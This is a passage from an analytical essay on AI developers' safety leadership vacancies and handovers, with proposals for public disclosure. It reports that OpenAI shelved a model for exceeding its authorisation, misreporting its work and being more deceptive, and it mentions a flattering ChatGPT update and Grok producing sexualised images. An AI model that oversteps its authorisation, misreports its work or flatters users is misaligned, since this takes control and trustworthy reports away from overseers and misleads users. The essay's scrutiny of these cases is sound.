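On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

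Jain said the model was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it did worse on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal could not identify in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The newspaper calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

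This is the clearest evidence that a company with staff to run the tests can hold back a release, even soon after losing its head of safety. Jain had been in the job for two or three months. News reports by then called Jain head of safety systems, without the word "interim", so OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent. OpenAI has not disclosed who decided to stop the release or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, so Jain may have made the decision or only explained it.

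The decision was also easier than some others. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that gave slightly too much help with a pathogen.

An earlier case suggests a rule may have mattered as much as the person in charge. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days and wrote that it would treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. The Preparedness post was empty then, but its scope did not include flattery. Seventeen months later, OpenAI cited similar problems when it shelved Astra, though much of its safety leadership had changed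 by then.

### Handovers and departures at other developers

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Officer without leaving the post empty. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 15, 2024), the company named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to succeed Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. McCandlish had held the role for about a year and stayed at the company, so Kaplan could ask him questions.

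Kaplan also took over with a written review of Anthropic's first year under the policy. The company had found a few lapses, such as a set of evaluations that staff finished three days late, and judged that none had posed more than minimal risk.

Handing a title from one founder to another is much easier than recruiting a specialist, so the comparison is too favorable to Anthropic. Both men also had another demanding job. A chief science officer who approves models may be judging his own department's work. The EU code tries to avoid this overlap for its independent monitor. Anthropic did open a separate post, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy.

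There is no public sign that Anthropic has changed the officer since. Its log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, lists no new officer, and the July version of the policy does not name the current one. But the log also omits the 2024 handover, so it might not show a later change. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter in which he warned that the world was in peril.

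CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had led work on safety or model behaviour at xAI had announced their departures in the weeks before users began getting Grok, the company's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people. None of the three gave a reason. CNN also reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had long objected to restrictions on Grok. Those objections could have led to both the departures and Grok's weak safeguards, in which case a stand-in would have changed little.

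Geoffrey Irving, who had led Google DeepMind's work on supervising AI systems more capable than people, had left for the British government's AI Safety Institute by early 2024. That February, DeepMind announced a new safety organisation under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor. It is not publicly known who handled Irving's duties in the meantime. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, saying they would continue to support responsible development there. OpenAI has since made the same argument for moving safety staff closer to the people who build the products.

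### Why the cases cannot settle the matter

These cases have no comparison group, since nobody can observe how OpenAI would have handled the same 2025 releases with a Head of Preparedness. Even a vacancy without a serious incident would prove little. If serious incidents occurred at random about once a year, whether or not anyone held the post, a 316-day vacancy would have a 42% chance of passing without one (e^(−316/365) ≈ 0.42). If the vacancy doubled that rate, the chance would still be 18%.

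Outsiders also cannot see most of the arrangements for covering these posts. A news report revealed that Patwardhan was managing the Preparedness team, and a spokesperson disclosed Agarwal's role in answer to a journalist. Other companies may have had excellent stand-ins or long vacancies that went unreported. OpenAI attracts more press coverage than its competitors, so a simple count of departures makes its record look worse.

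Such a count would mean little anyway, because people leave for so many reasons. Candela wanted to write code. Jan Leike left the Superalignment team after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, cited limits on what he could publish. Some reorganisations remove no one at first. When OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026, it moved all seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam had left by August. A source told Axios that the wider executive departures that summer were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

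### Disclosures that would help

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, wants people to judge developers by what outsiders can verify. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, applies this to OpenAI as well as its competitors. For safety posts, outsiders would need fairly little information:

1. When a senior safety post changes hands or falls vacant, the company publishes the date and the name or title of whoever is acting, within the 30 days that US agencies have to report a change of Chief AI Officer.
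2. When it splits up a safety unit, it publishes a list of the unit's duties, showing who now has each one and which it has dropped.
3. In each system card, it states which posts recommended and approved the release, and whether anyone was acting in them.
4. Once a year, it reports how many releases its reviewers delayed, restricted or stopped, and how often leadership went ahead against their advice or without it.

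The second disclosure would have cleared up most of the dispute about the Preparedness team. The fourth would show whether the Astra decision was exceptional. A company could inflate that figure by counting every minor postponement, so an outside evaluator should check a sample of the decisions it counts.
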